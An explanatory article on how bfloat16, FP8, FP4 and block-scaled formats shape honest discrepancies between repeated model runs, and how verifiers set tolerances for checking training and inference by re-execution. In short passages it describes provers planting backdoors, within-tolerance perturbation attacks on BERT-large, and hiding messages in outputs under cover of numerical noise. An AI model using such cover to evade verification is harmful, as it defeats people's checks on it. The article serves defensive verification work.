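# How low-precision formats and stochastic rounding change the honest discrepancy between two runs of the same model

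## Checking a run by repeating it, and why honest runs disagree

Training or running a neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, which anyone with the same inputs, the same program and enough hardware can repeat. In verification by re-execution, one party, the prover, claims to have trained a model in a declared way or to have produced an output with a declared model. Another party, the verifier, repeats all or part of the work and compares the numbers. However, two parties who both do exactly what they declared, on different graphics processors (GPUs), rarely get identical numbers. The size and pattern of the differences depend on the formats in which they store and add those numbers. Developers have moved much of this arithmetic from 32-bit formats to 16, 8 and even 4 bits, so the verifier needs to know what differences to expect between honest runs in each format.

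Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, imagine a small education company that pays a provider to fine-tune a large language model. The provider could plant a backdoor, add its own data, or save money by stopping early, and the client could not easily tell. With inference (running the finished model), the provider's main temptation is to save money by serving a smaller model than the one it charges for.

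### Replaying from a committed checkpoint

Each training step uses the current weights (the model's adjustable numbers) and a small batch of data to compute a gradient, then adjusts the weights slightly. Every so often, the prover saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights and the optimizer's internal state, and publishes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the checkpoint changes. The checkpoint is then committed, meaning the prover cannot swap it for another without detection. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the verifier then draws random segments of the run, ten segments of 50 steps each in the paper's experiments. For each segment, the verifier obtains the starting checkpoint and the list of batches, checks them against the published hashes, runs the 50 steps, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the prover's.

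Repeating the whole run from the beginning would take far more computation and work less well as a check. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, over 200 passes through its training data. They kept the initial weights, batch order and settings the same, and expressed the gap between original and repeat as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The gap was 0.001 when they repeated single steps from saved weights and 0.955 when they repeated the entire run, so the full repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Switching on the software's deterministic mode only reduced the full-run gap to 0.569.

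A small difference at one step changes the next gradient, which changes the next weights, and this run had 78,000 steps. A verifier who replays from a committed checkpoint starts from the prover's own weights, which already include the effects of all earlier steps, so only differences from the replayed steps remain.

A verifier who checks only a sample of segments can miss cheating in two ways. If the prover fabricated a tenth of the run, ten random draws all miss the fabricated part about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The verifier also has to check that the end weights of each segment match the starting weights of the next. Otherwise, a prover could commit pieces of one run and hand over the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues point this out and leave the extra check to a full implementation.

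Differences also build up during inference, because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes it back in as input, so one changed token alters everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with random sampling switched off. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), the outputs of reasoning models in a 16-bit format diverged on practically every problem within about 100 tokens across different GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes. The remedy is the same as in training. In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier runs a forward pass (the computation from input to output) over the input and the tokens the prover reported, then tests whether the remaining differences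 look like benign numerical noise.

If honest runs agreed bit for bit, checking a run by repeating it would not need statistics. Srivastava and colleagues describe a game in which an auditor retrains the model, and the auditor and trainer each arrange their checkpoint hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash summarises the hashes below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides walk down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs, and a judge with little computing power reruns only that stretch of training. But comparing hashes cannot show that two checkpoints are nearly equal. A single weight that differs in its last bit would fail the comparison just as a forged model would, so the judge would rule against an honest trainer at the first checkpoint.

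### Floating-point numbers

A computer with a fixed number of bits per value can hold only some of the real numbers and has to round the rest. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. A value has the form ±m × 2ᵉ: the sign takes one bit, the exponent e sets the scale, and the significand m, a binary fraction from 1 up to but not including 2, carries the digits. The number 6.5 is 1.625 × 2², and 1.625 in binary is 1.101, so 6.5 needs four significand bits. (The leading 1 is always there for normal numbers, so hardware does not store it, and a format has one more bit of precision than it has stored significand bits.)

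With p significand bits, the spacing s between neighbouring numbers from 2^e to 2^(e+1) is 2^(e−p+1), so it doubles at every power of two. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has p = 8, so its numbers are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2. Between 256 and 512 they are 2 apart, so bfloat16 cannot represent 257.

Round-to-nearest picks the closest representable number, and in a tie the one whose last significand digit is even. With three significand bits, 6.5 falls exactly between 6 (binary 1.10 × 2²) and 7 (1.11 × 2²), and rounds to 6. The IEEE 754 standard requires the basic operations to return what exact computation followed by one rounding would give, as Gao and Harms (2023) explain in *Half precision wave simulation*. Rounding moves a value by at most half a spacing. Relative to the value itself that is at most the unit roundoff, u = 2⁻ᵖ, which gives the standard model of rounding:

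fl(z) = z(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u.

The model does not hold for results too large for the format or for subnormal numbers, which are very close to zero and have fewer significant bits. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) gives u for the formats in current use; the spacing follows from p.

| Format | Significand bits (p) | Unit roundoff (u) | u as a percentage | Spacing between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
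| FP32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000006% | 2⁻²³ |
| FP16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.05% | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 2⁻⁸ | 0.4% | 2⁻⁷ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 2⁻⁴ | 6.25% | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 2⁻³ | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| FP4 E2M1 | 2 | 2⁻² | 25% | 0.5 |

The names of the small formats give the number of exponent bits and stored significand bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three stored significand bits. More exponent bits give a format a wider range. Bfloat16 has as many as FP32 and reaches about 3.4 × 10³⁸, while FP16 reaches only 65,504. But this leaves bfloat16 fewer bits for the significand, so its precision is only about three decimal digits, as Higham (2020) notes in *what is bfloat16 arithmetic*. E2M1 can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A typical program keeps activations and weights in bfloat16 or FP16, matrix inputs sometimes in FP8, and the accumulator, the register that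 holds a running sum, in FP32.

### Same numbers, different sums

Because every addition rounds, the result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. In bfloat16, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 is halfway between 256 and 258 and rounds to 256 both times. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Cancellation can make the discrepancy worse. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, where (65504 − 65504) + 1 is 1 but 65504 + (−65504 + 1) is 0, because −65503 rounds to −65504. Each addition follows the standard in both groupings.

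A GPU computes a long sum quickly by splitting it into pieces, giving each piece to a different group of threads, and combining the partial sums. These groupings are chosen automatically and depend on how many processing units the chip has. Some programs combine partial sums in whatever order they finish, which can change the result between two runs on one machine. More often, repeated runs on one machine match exactly, and differences appear when the run is repeated on a different type of GPU. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses "determinism" to mean getting the same bits every time on one machine, and "reproducibility" to mean getting the same bits on different hardware. Frameworks usually offer only determinism.

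Honest runs can also disagree because they use different kernels, the GPU programs that each carry out one operation. Libraries hold many kernels for matrix multiplication, and automatic tuning picks whichever runs fastest on the device. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same tuning search on three NVIDIA GPUs (A100, L40S and H100), it chose the same configuration on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one device changed the chosen configuration for 1 of the 9, because timing noise changed the ranking of candidates with nearly equal speeds. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) describes how a server may also switch kernels or split the sum differently when it groups the same request with different requests from other users.

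Even with the order fixed, the instructions can differ. Many chips can compute a × b + c as a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, or as a multiplication and then an addition, which rounds twice. With four significand bits, a fused multiply-add computes 1.125 × 1.125 − 1.25 as 1/64. With separate steps, the product 1.265625 first rounds to 1.25, and the answer is 0. Compilers make this choice differently on different hardware. Apple's GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the units that do most matrix multiplication, cut off low-order bits during their internal sums in ways that vary by generation and that the company does not document.

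Badash and colleagues show a four-term FP16 product whose exact value is 0.002. An A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0. They also report that the tensor cores of these two GPU generations share the same summation structure, so it is unclear whether the circuits or the software around them caused the difference.

For ordinary matrices, the differences are small but affect nearly every output element. Cooper and colleagues gave the three GPUs identical inputs for seven FP32 matrix products, using NVIDIA's standard library. No product was identical on all three. When two GPUs disagreed on a product, 88–99% of its elements differed, with maximum differences between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output scale. These maximums are roughly 800 to 14,000 times smaller than the unit roundoff of bfloat16, so if both machines then store their results in bfloat16, most of the differences disappear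 and a few grow to the full gap between adjacent bfloat16 values.

### Discrepancy and error

Quantization error is the difference between a value before and after rounding, within one run. Honest discrepancy is the difference between two runs that both followed the declared procedure. If two machines perform identical operations in the same order and both store 2.4 in E2M1, both get 2. The quantization error is 0.4, a sixth of the value, and the discrepancy is zero. The FP32 products above have tiny rounding errors but disagree between runs in nearly every element.

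Donaghy and colleagues trained a whole language model in int8, a crude 8-bit integer format with uniformly spaced values. They fixed every operation so that the run is bitwise reproducible, meaning it gives identical bits on every supported machine. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss differed by about 0.2 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss) from that of a bfloat16 version of the same model trained with the same recipe. An auditor who replays a step of the int8 run should still find a discrepancy of exactly zero. A cruder format therefore does not by itself make a run harder to check, but it does when something else already differs between the two machines, or when the rounding is random and the two runs draw different random bits.

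"Followed the declared procedure" also needs a careful definition. Cooper and colleagues once saw up to 37.6% of prompts diverge between GPUs that would otherwise have agreed, because the model's prompt template inserts the current date and their tests had run past midnight. An allowance for rounding should not cover this discrepancy, since it came from a difference in the input.

### Tolerance and its two failures

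A verifier who cannot expect two runs to match bit for bit has to set a tolerance, the largest discrepancy to accept. A tolerance that is too low leads the verifier to accuse honest provers, and one that is too high lets tampering through.

Nguyen and colleagues found that a spot-check can both reject honest runs and pass a forged one. They divide the distance between the verifier's and the prover's end weights by the distance the weights moved during the replay, so a segment scores 1 if the prover skipped it and left the weights unchanged. Their verifier repeats segments of its own training run and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. For two of their three small networks, the spot-check rejected no honest runs. The third was a convolutional network, whose GPU operations do not repeat bit for bit, and its tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. About 3% of honest runs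 still failed the spot-check. One forged run passed when the verifier checked a segment in which the prover had computed only 35 of the 50 steps, because the segment scored 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65. These models had at most 500,000 parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about large models, but a tolerance calibrated on noisy honest runs will be loose at any size.

Rounding-error theory gives a tolerance that no honest prover will exceed. When n numbers are added one after another, the computed sum lies within γₙ₋₁ · Σ|xᵢ| of the exact sum, where γₖ = ku/(1 − ku) and u is the unit roundoff. Two honest results can therefore differ by at most twice that amount. The bound loosens quickly as u grows. It stays finite up to almost 17 million additions in FP32, but for a sum accumulated in bfloat16 it gives no limit once there are 256 additions, because ku reaches 1.

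The worst-case bound is generous even in FP32. In experiments run entirely in that format, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *TAO* that actual differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than theoretical bounds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. They also tested attacks that added small changes inside the network to force a different answer while staying within the permitted range. Under the worst-case bound, up to 58.6% of attempts on the language model BERT-large succeeded. Under thresholds calibrated on measured differences between GPUs, no attack succeeded, even when the thresholds were loosened threefold. No honest run among 1,000 test inputs triggered a dispute, although that result is still compatible with a false-accusation rate of about 0.3%.

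The attack matters because a dishonest prover can choose its deviations, while hardware produces them at random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes a prover who exploits any gap in the checks but complies where detection is likely. Such a prover can plausibly blame its deviations on numerical noise. It can use this cover to hide messages in the parts of a model's output that the verifier cannot determine exactly.

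## bfloat16: most values agree and a few differ by a whole step

Storing results in bfloat16 removes most of the small FP32 differences between two GPUs but enlarges a few to a whole bfloat16 step.

### The probability of a rounding flip

Suppose the first run is about to store x and the second x + d, where the pre-rounding difference d is smaller than the spacing s between neighbouring representable numbers. Round-to-nearest switches from one representable number to the next at the midpoint between them, and these midpoints are also s apart. The two runs store different numbers only if a midpoint lies between x and x + d. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring midpoints, this happens with probability d/s. Such a rounding flip makes the stored numbers differ by exactly s, because at most one midpoint fits between x and x + d.

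For example, bfloat16 can represent 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between, and the midpoint is 1.00390625. If one machine computes 1.003906 and the other 1.003907, the first stores 1 and the second stores 1.0078125. The difference of one millionth has grown almost 8,000-fold. If they instead compute 1.005000 and 1.005001, both store 1.0078125 and the difference disappears.

Averaged over many values, the discrepancy after rounding is

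mean absolute discrepancy = (d/s) × s = d

mean square discrepancy = (d/s) × s² = d·s

Before rounding, the average discrepancy was d and the mean square was d². Rounding leaves the average unchanged but concentrates the discrepancy in a few values, which multiplies the mean square by s/d. The table shows the results for values between 1 and 2 with d = 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth. The last column is the square root of the mean square.

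| Stored format | Size of a flip (s) | Share of values that flip | Mean absolute discrepancy | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | – | – | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1,024 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁷ | 1 in 8,192 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FP8 E4M3 | 2⁻³ | 1 in 131,072 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

Values flip a sixteenth as often in FP8 as in bfloat16, but each flip is 16 times as large. If d varies from value to value, these formulas still hold with the average size of d in its place, provided that the size of d stays below s and does not depend on where x falls between the midpoints.

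The same pattern appears in a single hardware operation. The bfloat16 multiply-add in *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) rounds its result first to FP32 and then to bfloat16. On a small fraction of inputs, the result differs from that of a circuit that rounds directly to bfloat16, always by one unit in the last place.

### Where the assumptions fail

The difference d is not always small compared with s. When large terms of a sum nearly cancel, the result is close to zero, but the rounding errors are still in proportion to the large terms. The spacing shrinks with the result, because it is always between 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁷ times the value. If d = 2⁻²⁰, two runs will always disagree on an output just above 2⁻¹³, where s is also 2⁻²⁰.

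This makes a fixed absolute tolerance a poor choice, as *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows for a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. That tolerance rejects 1024.001 and 1024.002 as different, although both round to 1024 in bfloat16, and accepts 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are more than 100 bfloat16 steps apart.

The difference also grows large if the software rounds partial sums to bfloat16. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) compared search results from a healthy GPU with a matched reference. With bfloat16 partial sums, the ten best matches differed for 174 queries. With that one setting turned off, both returned the same ten matches for every query, with only two differences in order.

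When d exceeds s, it equals k whole steps plus a fraction f of a step. The stored values then differ by k + 1 steps with probability f and by k steps otherwise. The mean discrepancy is still d, and the mean square is d² + f(1 − f)s². Rounding therefore adds at most s²/4 to the mean square, which hardly matters when d is much larger than s.

Values may also be spread unevenly between midpoints. The sum of two bfloat16 numbers often falls exactly on a midpoint. For example, 1 + 1.0078125 is halfway between 2 and its upper neighbour, 2.015625. A tiny extra term then decides the rounding direction, so two runs can round to different values however small d is. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) found sums of this kind in Flash Attention, a widely used attention kernel. Small leftover terms repeatedly pushed them past the midpoint in the same direction, so the rounding errors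 built up instead of cancelling.

### What an average and a maximum measure

Of a million values between 1 and 2, again with d = 2⁻²⁰, about 122 flip in bfloat16. The largest discrepancy is 0.0078, and it would be the same if the two machines agreed ten times more closely, because about 12 values would still flip. The maximum therefore mostly reflects the format. The median is zero, and the mean is about one millionth and depends on how closely the machines agree.

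The maximum varies widely between small samples. A vector of 4,096 such values, a common width for a language model's layers, has a 39% chance of containing at least one flip. A verifier who calibrated on a few vectors without flips would set the tolerance to zero and soon accuse an honest prover. But if the verifier only requires that no value be off by more than one step, a dishonest prover can move every value by one step, which leaves the maximum unchanged but makes the mean 8,192 times as large. Both the maximum and the mean are therefore worth checking.

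*TOPLOC* (2025) verifies inference using a model's last hidden activations. It sets separate limits on exponent mismatches and on the mean and median error of the significand. For bfloat16, it allows a mean error of 10 last-place units and a median of 8. These activations have passed through the whole model, and each layer can enlarge the differences it receives. In a single matrix product, most values agree exactly, so a median limit of 8 would be far too high.

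### From one flip to every value

Suppose one value in a vector of 4,096 flips by 2⁻⁷, and the vector then enters another matrix product with weights of typical size 1/64. The flip changes each of the 4,096 outputs by about 2⁻¹³, which is 128 times the original d. About one output in 64 now flips, or 64 in all. Their effects on the next layer add up with random signs, so the difference there is about √64 = 8 times larger again, and one value in eight flips.

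In this simplified model, the root mean square discrepancy after one rounding, √(d·s), becomes the typical pre-rounding difference in the next layer. Repeating this pushes d towards s within a few layers and then stops, because √(s·s) = s. After that, each rounding adds at most s²/4 to the mean square, so the discrepancy grows slowly.

This model ignores the normalisation steps and skip connections in real transformers, but its prediction is still reasonably accurate. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, reports that rounding differences in a bfloat16 GPT model with up to 128 layers stayed within a small constant times the format's precision. Llama and Mamba models behaved similarly.

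It also explains why the choice of format matters even though one rounding leaves the mean discrepancy unchanged. After many layers, the discrepancy is roughly proportional to s, regardless of the initial d. On this reasoning, moving from bfloat16 to FP16 should reduce the discrepancy about eightfold.

Gradients can be much more sensitive to precision than hidden states. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compared bfloat16 and FP32 versions of Gemma-4, Google's open model. The hidden states differed by a median of 0.3–1.3%, not far above the 0.4% that a single rounding can cause. But on text prompts of about 2,260 tokens, the gradients in the lowest 12 layers of the 12-billion-parameter model had cosine similarities between −0.47 and +0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

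These figures measure error against a more precise run, not the discrepancy between two honest runs. Still, noise of about 10⁻⁴ was enough to spoil most of the gradients tested, though long text prompts were less affected. Two honest bfloat16 runs can easily differ by more than 10⁻⁴ after many layers, so a verifier who replays training steps should not assume that the gradients agree whenever the forward passes do.

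### The top token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and greedy decoding outputs the token with the highest logit. A numerical disturbance changes that choice only if it raises another token's logit, relative to the highest, by more than the gap between them. Whether the token changes therefore depends on the gap as well as the size of the disturbance, and a small disturbance can be enough if the top two logits are nearly tied.

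*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, later retitled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) gives an example. In one bfloat16 run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have". The logit gap was 0.125 in the first run, which is the bfloat16 spacing between 16 and 32, and almost zero in the second. These gaps are consistent with one logit moving by one step.

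Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding on five mathematics and coding benchmarks. They used 12 configurations: two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

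| | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| AIME'24, output length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| MATH500, accuracy (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500, output length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. Comparing individual outputs is a better guide. On MATH500, more than 90% of examples diverged somewhere among the bfloat16 runs, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP16 helped less consistently. On AIME'24, the Llama-based reasoning model's accuracy varied more in FP16 (6.0 points) than in bfloat16 (4.6 points).

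Measurements by Cooper and colleagues help explain why eight times finer spacing makes so little difference to long outputs. Over 2.6 million decoded positions, the top two tokens were within 0.1 nats of each other about 1% of the time, and the share within any smaller gap was proportionally lower. Changing the GPU in bfloat16 shifted the gap by a median of 0.063 nats. If every shift were that size, roughly 0.3% of tokens would change, since only half of the shifts would narrow the gap. About 60% of 300-token outputs would then diverge. If the shift were eight times smaller, only 11% of 300-token outputs would diverge, but 98% of 10,000-token outputs still would.

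Cooper and colleagues made a more careful prediction of this kind for every combination of model, benchmark and method where they saw divergence. The median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. Near-ties become rarer only in proportion to their size, so each tenfold cut in numerical noise still leaves a tenth of the changed tokens.

*On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that noise in FP16 and bfloat16 matrix products never changed which output was largest in its trials. This result does not apply to a full language model, because the trials covered only isolated matrix products, while a model passes differences through dozens of layers and then makes hundreds or thousands of choices in a row.

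### Two engines with the same weights

In reinforcement learning, a fast inference engine generates the model's answers, and a separate training engine recomputes the probabilities of the same tokens from the same weights. Any difference between the two sets of probabilities is numerical, and it can destabilise training. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They generated 32 answers to each question from two sets of competition mathematics problems and compared the probabilities that the two engines assigned to each whole answer. The mismatch grew with the length of the answer in bfloat16, and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

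This is more than the eightfold difference in spacing, possibly because the two engines' log-probabilities can disagree in two ways. The random scatter between them should shrink in proportion to the spacing, by a factor of 8, while their average difference over sampled answers should shrink with the square of the spacing, by a factor of 64. A measure that combines the two would shrink by a factor between 8 and 64.

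The model scored 50.4% in bfloat16 and 50.6% in FP16 on one set of problems with answers limited to 8,000 tokens, so FP16 reduced the discrepancy between the engines without noticeably improving the answers. Training in FP16 requires loss scaling to keep small gradients from rounding to zero.

*bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) criticises remedies of this type because they make the engines agree but leave a second gap, between the precise copy of the weights that the optimizer updates and the rounded copy that both engines use. This gap is a real concern for whoever trains the model. It matters less to a verifier, because a prover and a verifier who round the same weights in the same way share the rounding error, so it creates no discrepancy between their results.

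### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When two experts are nearly tied for the last spot, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the router picks. The layer's output then changes by an amount that depends on how much the two experts' outputs differ, not on the spacing s.

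In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 2,048 mathematics problems through an inference engine and a training engine with the same 30-billion-parameter model. About 10% of routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines, a measure of how far apart their token probabilities were, was 1.5 × 10⁻³. When the training engine reused the recorded expert choices, the divergence fell to 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. An 8-billion-parameter model without experts had a divergence of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴, so routing accounted for most of the extra discrepancy.

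The extra discrepancy is mainly in the extremes. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the log-probabilities that two bfloat16 engines gave to the most likely tokens at 6,000 positions. The median difference was zero for both a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model, which has no routing.

| Difference in log-probability | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
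|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.31 | 2.06 |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |
| Share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |

Even where both engines chose the same experts in every layer, the standard deviation was 0.240, three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that different routing at earlier tokens may be responsible. A model caches intermediate results for earlier tokens and reads them at each new token, so differences in those results persist.

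In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) tested this persistence in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which adds up the outputs of six experts. Zhu changed only the order of addition, at one layer and one token, and let the model continue. After a Chinese prompt about a friend's phone call, the possible orders fell into 360 groups, with identical numerical results within each group. The continuation was about layoffs in 202 of these groups and about hiring in 113.

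Zhu also took one reordered run that had produced the same next token as the normal run, and added the difference between their caches to a fresh copy of the normal run. The copy then followed the reordered run exactly for seven more tokens. A verifier who compares only tokens can therefore miss a difference that already exists in the internal states. The experiments ran on a CPU with deliberately chosen orders, so they do not measure how often real hardware causes such differences. Under one of the four rounding schemes Zhu tried, changing the order never changed the text.

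### When nobody declared the precision

In each of these comparisons, both sides used the same number format. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, varied the format and held everything else fixed. They ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 mathematics problems with greedy decoding on one type of GPU. Runs repeated in the same format, either bfloat16 or FP16, matched exactly, but a bfloat16 run and an FP16 run produced the same output for only 41 of the 100 problems. On two coding benchmarks, the outputs matched on 36% and 30% of problems.

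Outputs again tended to diverge where the top two logits were nearly tied. At the point of comparison, hidden states differed about as much in the outputs that agreed as in those that diverged, but the average gap between the top two logits was 5.7 when outputs agreed and 0.04 when they diverged. In 30 of the 59 diverging outputs, the gap was exactly zero because bfloat16 had rounded two different logits to the same number.

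The d/s rule does not apply here because the two runs round to different sets of numbers. Only one FP16 number in eight is also a bfloat16 number. If both runs start from the same value, about seven in eight of their stored results will differ, by a quarter of a bfloat16 step on average. For values near 1, this is about 2,000 times the mean discrepancy in the earlier example. The discrepancy is, in effect, one run's quantization error. The weights also differ slightly. When Du and colleagues stored them in the two formats but did all the arithmetic in FP32, the outputs agreed on only 88% of the mathematics problems.

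If a prover declared the model, the prompt and greedy decoding but not the format, both runs followed the declared procedure, so their disagreement is honest discrepancy by the definition used here. A verifier who accepts it has to tolerate different outputs on most prompts, which leaves little to check. Comparing accuracy would not help much. On Qwen2.5-3B, the two formats scored 27% and 28% on the mathematics problems, but 19 of the 100 answers were right in one format and wrong in the other.

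Treating the declaration as incomplete is more sensible. Du and colleagues note that library defaults can put one server in bfloat16 and another in FP16, so an honest operator may not have chosen the format deliberately. But the operator can look it up and record it, which is much easier than predicting how an unfamiliar GPU will order its sums. The format also has to be recorded before the check, because otherwise a dishonest prover can wait for the verifier's result and then name whichever format makes the disagreement look innocent.

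If the number format is missing from a run's record, it is easy to recover because runs in the same format can repeat exactly. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, inference was bitwise identical once the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernel variant and number of GPUs sharing each matrix were fixed. Batch size could still change the result unless the kernels are batch-invariant. A verifier with the same setup can run both formats and see which one matches exactly. On a different GPU model, neither will match exactly, so the verifier has to judge which format's ordinary noise the difference resembles.

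## Scale factors shared by many numbers: FP8, microscaling and loss scaling

Bfloat16 covers the same range as FP32, so software can round almost any value to it directly. FP8 and FP4 cover much less. The FP8 format E4M3 runs from 2⁻⁹ to 448, and the FP4 format E2M1 only from 0.5 to 6. Many gradients are far smaller than either lower limit and would round to zero. Software therefore divides a group of values by a common scale factor before rounding, and keeps the factor so that it can undo the division later:

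value ≈ scale × stored element

The shared scale is set from the largest magnitude in the group, so that this value lands near the top of the format's range. Every rounded value in the group therefore depends on that maximum. If the maximum differs slightly between two honest runs, they can use different scales and round the whole group differently.

A verifier is likely to encounter these formats in large training runs. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained on 10 trillion tokens, using 4-bit arithmetic for most of the matrix products. The optimizer kept its own copy of the weights in FP32, and the software made 4-bit copies only as inputs to those products. A checkpoint from such a run contains FP32 weights, so a scale disagreement affects it through the gradients.

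### One scale for a whole tensor

The simplest scheme gives each tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's activations) a single FP32 scale. In NVIDIA's *FP8 Current Scaling*, the software finds the tensor's maximum, divides it by 448 to get the scale, and rounds every scaled value to E4M3. For gradients it uses E5M2 by default, which has less precision but reaches 57,344.

Even a small change in a tensor's maximum changes its FP32 scale. Suppose the largest value in a bfloat16 tensor is 1 in one run and 1.0078125 in the other. The second scale is then 0.78% larger. If the tensor's values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 9% of the stored elements change, and the other nonzero elements decode to numbers 0.78% larger. A difference in one value therefore changes every nonzero element after decoding, whereas in bfloat16 most values agree exactly between the runs.

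Finding a tensor's maximum before scaling it requires reading the tensor twice. NVIDIA's *FP8 Delayed Scaling* avoids this by computing the scale from the maxima of earlier steps, by default the largest of the last 1,024, and clipping any new value that is too large. This can help a verifier because, if the checkpoint includes the history of maxima, both runs start with the same scale and keep it until a larger maximum enters the window or the old one leaves it. A verifier who starts with an empty history may compute different scales from the first step.

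When several GPUs split the work, they normally share their maxima. NVIDIA's *Common API* has an option to turn this off, so that each GPU keeps its own history and scales. The checkpoint must then include every GPU's history, or a resumed run will not match the original exactly.

### Block scales

With one scale per tensor, a single very large value pushes the small ones towards zero. Microscaling (MX) formats reduce this effect by giving each small block of values its own scale. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) defines these formats for the Open Compute Project, an industry standards group. In MXFP8 and MXFP4, each block of 32 values shares a scale stored in E8M0 format, which has eight exponent bits and no significand bits, so it can represent only powers of two.

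The OCP rule sets a block's scale by taking the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's maximum and dividing it by the largest power of two in the element format, which is 256 for E4M3 and 4 for E2M1. The software then divides each value by the scale, rounds it, and clamps anything too large to the format's largest value. An MXFP4 block with a maximum of 7 gets a scale of 1, so the 7 becomes 6. *Training LLMs with MXFP4* (Tseng, Yu and Park, 2025) estimates that this rule clips about 3% of values.

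*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (Mishra, Stosic and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the maximum by the largest value the element format can represent (448 for E4M3, 6 for E2M1) and rounds the result up to a power of two, so that nothing overflows. In the paper's tests on an 843-million-parameter model, the OCP rule caused training problems, and rounding up removed them.

NVIDIA's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 and stores each block scale in E4M3. Because E4M3 has a narrow range, the tensor also gets an FP32 scale:

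tensor scale = tensor maximum / (448 × 6)

block scale = (block maximum / 6) / tensor scale, rounded to E4M3

| Scheme | Elements | Values per scale | Scale format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-wide FP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | Whole tensor | FP32 |
| MXFP8 | E4M3 or E5M2 | 32 | Power of two |
| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | Power of two |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | E4M3, plus one FP32 scale per tensor |

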